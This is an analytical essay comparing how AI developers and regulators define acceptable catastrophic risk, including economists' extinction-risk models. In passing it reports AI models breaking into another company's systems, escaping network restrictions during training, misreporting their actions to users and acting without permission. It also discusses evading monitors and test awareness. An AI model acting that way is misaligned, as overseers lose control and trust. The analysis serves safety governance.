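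OpenAI must not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability must meet the same condition during development. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and the minimum result they will accept. They then assess the residual risk, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company estimates the remaining risk but has no published limit to compare it with. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

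The newer governance document describes how OpenAI has sometimes taken the useful precaution of treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The document also sorts abilities relevant to loss of control into three provisional tiers. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading control. OpenAI sets no maximum residual risk for any tier. It would also struggle to estimate the risk from a top-tier model, since monitoring is one of the main sources of evidence.

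### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company called this a preliminary finding and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In July another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

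OpenAI's existing rule for Critical models requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. By then it had stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that some Astra training and evaluation met the new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused.

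OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the missing Critical standard, and that it followed its rule by halting whatever did not meet them. In that case, it wrote the standard after building a model that needed one, and Koessler and colleagues warn against doing it in that order.

The requirements did include numbers. Software checks every fragment of text the monitored models produce, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could check these times, but they do not measure how likely a model is to cause irreversible damage before anyone stops it.

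In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later, the company began releasing it to selected customers, but limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Outsiders knew about several of the safeguards beforehand, but the published standard for the release was still "sufficiently minimize", which didn't specify how much risk could remain.

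### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

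OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards". The closest published standard is in the 2025 framework, where OpenAI suggests arguing that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming but gives no threshold.

Jain compared the model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can reveal a decline in safety, but it cannot show that the predecessor was safe enough. It can also miss a growing danger. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it ten times as many tasks, it will misbehave five times as often overall.

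The decision shows that poor alignment results can stop a release at OpenAI. But it was a fairly easy decision, because OpenAI already had a flagship model less than a month old. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers loved and only the safety staff worried about.

### Safety cases for training runs

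On 20 September a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, the company proposed that developers build safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

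*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes a proposal that combines alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tests. They would hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning. They would also keep tamper-proof records and use a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. "Blocking thresholds" would apply if a model recognised too often that it was being tested, but the article gives no values for them.

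It also does not report how strong a safety case must be. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines did not cover use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Zvi was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

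By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but they must still decide what is sufficient. OpenAI is more definite about internet access. It believes models should not have it during frontier training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This is a sensible test, although a more capable model might find an escape route that those models missed.

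### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, with limits that developers could raise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A company applying this pledge would still have to decide how much risk of losing control is too much.

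They suggested measuring a model's ability partly by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a 1 in 8 chance would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave it a 1 in 4 chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Even a perfect measure of ability would only show when a model had reached the limit, and developers would still have to agree how reliable their monitoring must be before going further.

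### Google DeepMind on misalignment

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 also has lower "tracked" levels, including one for misalignment. A model reaches that level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

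The company can accept the risk from such a model if the company's safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to "an acceptable level", or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. "Very unlikely" is as imprecise as Anthropic's grades. The second condition also lets the company rely on the model's alignment instead of adding safeguards, so any error in judging the model's tendencies matters a great deal.

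This still improves on version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), which set no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" for misalignment. But calling a risk acceptable once it has reached an acceptable level is circular. The company lists what its staff should consider, such as how well the safeguards work and how serious past incidents were. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

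These conditions apply when the company releases a model or uses it internally for high-risk work. The company requires only adequate security for further development, so it could keep training a model that it considered too dangerous to use. OpenAI's September incident happened during training, so a rule that covers only the use of a model can apply too late.

### xAI's limits on test scores

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December of that year, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, its "dishonesty rate" on a benchmark called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

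MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe. Testers ask the model a question neutrally, then pressure it to lie, and compare the answers. For example, a model might acknowledge that a product is faulty but deny it when told to act as a salesperson.

The MASK limit has the same value as Yudkowsky's bar, but it measures something entirely different. To turn a dishonesty rate into a risk of catastrophe, xAI would need at least two more numbers: how often a lie could contribute to a catastrophe, and how often such a lie would actually cause one. Suppose a model faces ten dangerous situations a year and lies in half of them. If one such lie in 10,000 causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is

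10 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.05%.

If one in 100 does, the yearly risk is about 5%. The MASK score is the same in both cases.

The model may also lie more or less often in those situations than in the test. MASK pressures a model to lie for someone else, whereas a scheming model would lie for its own ends, perhaps only when it expected to get away with it. xAI itself warned that models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A low rate of lying on MASK provides little reassurance, though a very dishonest model would still be a concern because its developers could not trust what it told them about its own actions.

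The limit on restricted questions is easier to connect to a real danger, but it allows more than it appears to. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who reworded a question 14 times would probably succeed. In practice, attempts are not independent and xAI might block the user, but a score based on single questions doesn't measure either effect.

xAI had first adopted the MASK limit in August 2025, in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). About a week later, it announced a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said the model was less capable of dangerous tasks than Grok 4 and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. These reasons may have some merit, but the limit made no exception for programming models. A coding agent may also have more opportunity than a chatbot to tamper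 with software.

xAI dropped both numerical limits in its June 2026 framework. It now says it considers "risk tiers" and safety margins when deciding whether to accept residual risk, but it doesn't define the tiers. Two of its sentences on residual risk match OpenAI's governance document, published a month earlier, word for word. OpenAI does go on to describe its tiers. The MASK limit was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but publishing it allowed a critic to show that xAI had exceeded it. A score of 71.9% would not clearly breach anything in the new framework.

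### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A company that judges a model by its marginal risk counts only the danger the model adds to what already exists. On this reasoning, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

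Google DeepMind also considers rivals when it assesses misuse. If similar public models have few safeguards, it regards the marginal risk of its own release as probably low. It does not list rivals' models as a consideration for misalignment, though it may accept a level of security that matches its rivals' level. xAI has no comparable clause in its rules for accepting risk.

Google DeepMind's distinction fits Koessler and colleagues' view that marginal risk is a better measure for existing dangers than for new ones. A second misaligned model adds another system that might escape, whatever the first one does. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its categories, including self-improvement, whose dangers include losing control of the AI.

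Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One abandons most of its safeguards, and its risk rises to 2%. The other four each decide that an extra 0.4 percentage points would not be a meaningful increase, so they relax their safeguards enough to add that much risk, and do the same again a year later.

| Situation | Risk from the careless developer | Risk from each of the others | Total yearly risk |
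|---|---|---|---|
| All five keep their safeguards | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| One abandons most of them | 2% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| The other four relax once | 2% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| The other four relax again | 2% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

Each of the four is still safer than the careless developer and can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk at each step. Together they have more than doubled the total risk. A limit on the combined increase from the original 1% would prevent this, but neither company's framework contains one.

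### The companies' defence and the case against it

Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. This is convincing for model theft, because a thief can steal the least protected of several similar models, but less convincing for misalignment, because one careful company still lowers the total risk.

OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards above a rival's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". That condition stops it from undercutting the rival, but lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else may go. OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether others had comparable standards, and says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose ground, and in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* it calls for "agreed-upon baselines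 for the rigor of technical safeguards", which its own framework does not supply.

The companies also have a reason to avoid numbers, since nobody can yet estimate these risks well. xAI says it is difficult to predict how likely particular loss-of-control scenarios are. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but a company can still set a limit on the risk before it knows how to measure it.

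Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. Normally, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then compares its later findings with them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI commit in advance to little more than the word "acceptable" or "sufficiently", and decide what it means once they have a model they want to use.

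Criteria set in advance need not include a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", a safety goal that engineers can check a design against. An AI developer could similarly require that no single safeguard failure would let a model escape the developer's control, and an auditor could then look for a failure that would.

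## Weighing extinction risk against benefits: Jones and Bostrom

Some economists and philosophers calculate the acceptable risk of extinction from what people would gain by taking it. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on how they value wealth, long lives and future generations.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they choose. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When they switch the AI off, they keep the higher consumption permanently.

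To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs a value for a year of life. He puts it at about $250,000 for Americans, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything therefore costs as much as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10%, so it is worth running. As people get richer they value life more highly, and they should switch the AI off once

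v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Here g/δ is 10, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5. Since v is already 6, they should never switch the AI on. Jones acknowledges that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

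How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the parameter economists use to represent how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, they should accept a risk of only about 2%.

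### Why one parameter moves the answer so far

The table below applies Jones's formula for wellbeing, which is set so that a year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6.

| Consumption | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 | If γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 55 times as high | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

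With γ at 1, wellbeing can rise forever, so enough wealth could justify almost any gamble. With γ at 2, it can never exceed 7. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich would improve life by only a sixth, and could not justify a large chance of losing all of it. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, the gamble is worth taking only if

(1 − p) × 7 > 6,

which means that p, the risk of extinction, must be below 1/7, or about 14%. Jones's fuller model also allows for 2% growth a year without AI. This halves the cutoff to about 7%, because people would be giving up a future that was getting better anyway.

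In that model, people either adopt the AI permanently, accepting the whole risk at once, or never adopt it. Jones also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
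| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. The model discounts later years by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying first, so a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5% and raises this value to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even without extra wealth, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, for this gain.

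Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing, since they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Many economists use values above 1, but they estimate γ from how people behave at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how much people value becoming 55 times richer. The cutoffs that assume no gain in lifespan depend heavily on extrapolating from those ordinary incomes.

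In the model, the acceptable risk also depends on a person's consumption, so no single limit suits everyone. With γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

Jones notes that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, which would justify stricter cutoffs. The nuclear limits on individual risk also don't account for this difference.

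### Replies and extensions to Jones

Tom Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends Jones's paper in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. Houlden points out that the simpler model has no growth unless the AI is running, and adds 2% growth without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case people should no longer use the AI at all. In most other cases the effect is modest.

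Houlden also tests a six-month pause for safety research, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%. A pause that cuts the risk to 0.95% or 0.9% is worthwhile only if γ is close to 1 and either people discount the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the added safety. These results depend on the assumed 30% growth, because at that rate each month of waiting gives up a lot of growth.

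Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, to argue for heavy spending on safety. The value people usually place on their own lives implies they would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. A risk below the cutoff may therefore still be worth reducing, which is also the principle behind ALARP.

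### Bostrom's cutoff for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where a player who refuses to play is safe.

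Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting. Suppose they can expect L0 more years of life without superintelligence and L1 if it succeeds, and that failure kills everyone immediately. Launching raises their expected lifespan if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0,

or

p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years. For L1, he assumes that everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years, so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

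The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff falls to 33%. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he assumes in this calculation that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing. If the chance of a cure were only 1%, and people otherwise had 40 years left, they could expect about 54 more years after success, and the cutoff would be 25%.

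The cutoff is also lower if people might gain much longer lives without superintelligence. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter objected that the paper gives no probability to medical breakthroughs of this kind. If ordinary research had a 50% chance of giving people the same 1,400 years, L0 would be 720 years and the cutoff would fall to 49%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

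Another commenter pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome. If a few people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, launching would be worthwhile only below

p = (1,400 − 40)/2,800 ≈ 49%.

Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, because his p is the risk of extinction and a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive.

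People may also value the next 40 years of their lives more than a later 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He models this with a parameter like Jones's γ, applied to years of life instead of consumption, and takes a value of 0.26 from health economics. In the simple calculation above, that value lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 93%. A value of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%. Nobody knows whether preferences about ordinary lifespans apply to lifespans of many centuries.

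### Why a cutoff is the wrong question if waiting helps

Bostrom's 97% cutoff comes from comparing launching now with never launching. But people could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% and halves every year. Launching now would meet the cutoff, and everyone would have a 50% chance of surviving. If people wait four years, the risk falls to about 3%. Even with the 2.5% yearly death rate that Bostrom assumes, someone alive today would have about an 88% chance of living until the launch and surviving it.

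To find the best time, let h be the yearly death rate and p(t) the risk of extinction if people launch at time t. Someone alive today benefits only if they live until the launch and the launch succeeds. The probability of both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

This is highest when its rate of change is zero:

−h(1 − p(t)) − p′(t) = 0,

or

−p′(t) = h(1 − p(t)).

People should keep waiting to launch the AI as long as the yearly drop in the risk of catastrophe is larger than the yearly chance that a person dies just before a launch that would have succeeded.

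Suppose the death rate is 1% a year and the risk is 10%. The right side is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points a year. People should wait if another year of research would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but launch if it would cut the risk only to 9.5%. The risk today is 10% in both cases, so a fixed limit on risk would lead to the same decision in both.

If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, the rule gives a simple stopping point. Let r be the continuous rate of decline, so that −p′ = rp. People should then launch when

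p = h/(h + r).

Bostrom's formula also includes the small death rate that remains after a successful launch, but this term hardly changes the result. The second column of the table below follows from his formula, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times.

| How much the risk falls each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
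|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its value | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| By 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| By 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The acceptable risk is higher when safety research progresses slowly. If research barely reduces the danger, people die during the delay and the AI becomes little safer, so in the model it is better to launch even when the chance of extinction is 50%.

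These recommendations are sensitive to how people value the future. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its value a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years. If they also expect life after success to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Adding Bostrom's mild aversion to gambling with years of life makes the best wait about four years.

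Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, and so an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die much later. With a death rate of 0.8%, if the risk fell by 10% of its value each year, people should launch when it reached 6% or 7%, not 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for waits of a few years.

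The rule can also fail if risk drops suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects. Suppose the risk will stay at 99% for ten years and then fall to 1% when researchers make a crucial discovery. Waiting one year would not lower the risk, so people following the rule would launch immediately, with a 1% chance of survival. With a death rate of 1% a year, waiting for the discovery would give them about a 90% chance. People therefore have to compare all possible launch dates, which requires forecasting the risk at each date and not just next year's progress.

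### Where Bostrom would put the pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach that point quickly, then pause before using the system widely.

In one scenario, extinction risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends. By then the risk has fallen to about 26%. A longer pause isn't worthwhile in the model because another year of work would reduce the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points.

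This advice assumes that researchers can safely study such a system before releasing it, which Yudkowsky doubts. If the system could escape during the pause, some of the risk would come before the launch, and people would face that risk sooner if developers hurried to build it.

Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 10% chance of causing extinction would pass nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% chance eight times out of ten, so the tests reliably catch only very dangerous systems. Using them still improves the expected outcome in every scenario. But in one case they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because encouraging results can lead people to launch sooner.

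### Counting future generations

In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the opposite approach to future people, arguing that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million years of that future on average, far more than the hundred years lost to a century's delay.

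In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a stronger claim by Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies at least 10^16 future lives, over a million times the number of people alive today.

The rule for waiting still applies on this view, but h is now the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity while people wait, because individual deaths no longer end the future that matters. If h is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% of its value each year, people should wait until the AI risk is about 0.9%, which would take about 22 years if it started at 10%. On the person-affecting version of the calculation, they should launch immediately, because 10% is already below the stopping point of 19%.

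Jones found that caring more about the future can also raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the acceptable risk approaches zero as people stop discounting future generations. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk to about 91%, because every later generation lives longer. This example holds the birth rate constant, so the population also grows faster. Jones gets an acceptable risk of 50% when the number of births each year is fixed, lives are twice as long and the future is not discounted.

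These results are compatible with the argument for delay. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so rejecting AI means giving up the longer lives forever. If people could get the same benefit later, from safer AI or ordinary medicine, only the generations alive in the meantime would gain from launching now. Someone who cared equally about all future people would accept very little risk of extinction for that gain.

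Critics in the discussion of Bostrom's paper objected to his leaving out future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a generation that had 40 years left to live and could gain 1,400 years should have accepted any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success. Any generation that gambled at those odds would probably have ended humanity.

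Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible ethical theory. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Bostrom thought his former colleague Toby Ord had achieved very little by trying to bring more concern for future generations into British policy. The critic answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction.

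The evidence on what people want is mixed. Another commenter cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. The critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Neither point comes close to showing how many extra years of life people would want in exchange for accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

### Preferences and consent

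Expected lifespan also leaves out much of what living people care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that people want their children to be happy, the world to survive, and their lives to take place in a world they understand. In his view, a planner makes the decision in Bostrom's surgery analogy, and the patient's preferences are ignored. Bostrom replied that a real patient would still decide, and that calculating the tradeoffs could inform the choice. He also thinks concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for elderly parents, which favours haste.

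Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as an argument for speed even though Bostrom says it does not by itself support any policy. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, added that a pause near the end might make sense but would be risky. Bostrom warns that a pause could, among other dangers, move AI work to less careful countries or become permanent.

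Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Unlike a heart patient who chooses to have an operation, someone who launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's results suggest that such a vote could divide people by age and health, because the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, while the young could wait decades for the risk to fall.

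## Seoul, Brussels and the question of who may set the level

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Governments have so far asked much less of AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to choose and name the point at which a risk would be intolerable. The European Union now expects the largest developers to choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, write them down and justify them to a regulator.

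### The promises at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by early 2025. According to the UK government, the frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would also take advice on their thresholds from their home governments, "as appropriate".

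The commitments did not require companies to state a probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. Governments at the summit made a similar statement about identifying thresholds and did not name a level either.

Many companies have since published frameworks, and most based their thresholds on model capabilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that companies' biology thresholds were typically slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them, though someone still has to decide how much help is "significant".

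Companies have explained little about how they chose these thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not described how it defined its own. Google DeepMind attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

The companies partly kept their promise. They named thresholds at which a model needs safeguards, but the promise to stop depends on a second threshold, for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI define that threshold in their frameworks with little more than the word "acceptable". Anthropic has withdrawn its own unconditional promise to pause. A government would have difficulty showing that a company had broken the Seoul commitments.

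### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or in another way. Independent experts, including Bengio, Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. Anderljung also co-wrote the GovAI paper on risk thresholds with Koessler.

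| Step | What the company must do | Does it need a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | List the systemic risks its model could pose, including some that the code specifies, such as loss of control | No |
| Estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of each harm | Yes, but "unlikely" is enough |
| Set criteria | Define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one the model has not reached | No |
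| Allow for error | Add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail | No |
| Decide | Go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | No |
| Report | Give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before release | No |

The code requires capability tiers to be measurable, but not the risk they are supposed to limit. A company may express its risk estimates as percentages, and one format the code suggests is "X-Y%" set against "X-Y EUR damage", with the company supplying the numbers. It can also rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

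METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote a template for companies based on a draft of the code. In the template's cybersecurity example, risk becomes unacceptable without adequate safeguards once a model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A company using the template would say that it had considered the scale and probability of harm, but it would not have to say what probability it would accept.

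The code is stricter than the companies' own frameworks in some respects. A company must find the risk acceptable before it continues developing a model, sells it or uses it, whereas Google DeepMind requires only adequate security for further development. The company must also judge the overall risk from a model, a step that Ziosi and colleagues found missing or unclear in many frameworks. Finally, it must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which a regulator can check later.

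CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that although companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, they must do so in advance, so they can't relax their criteria when they are about to release a model. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a company may already have a product nearly ready to sell when it sets those criteria. Its first framework is due within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company may also revise the framework later if it records what changed and why, and shows the new version to the AI Office within five business days. That would at least make a change such as xAI's removal of its test-score limits hard to miss.

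The company first judges whether its criteria are good enough, and the AI Office can then disagree. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, so the Office could decide that the company's criteria were too loose. But the code sets no maximum risk to compare them with.

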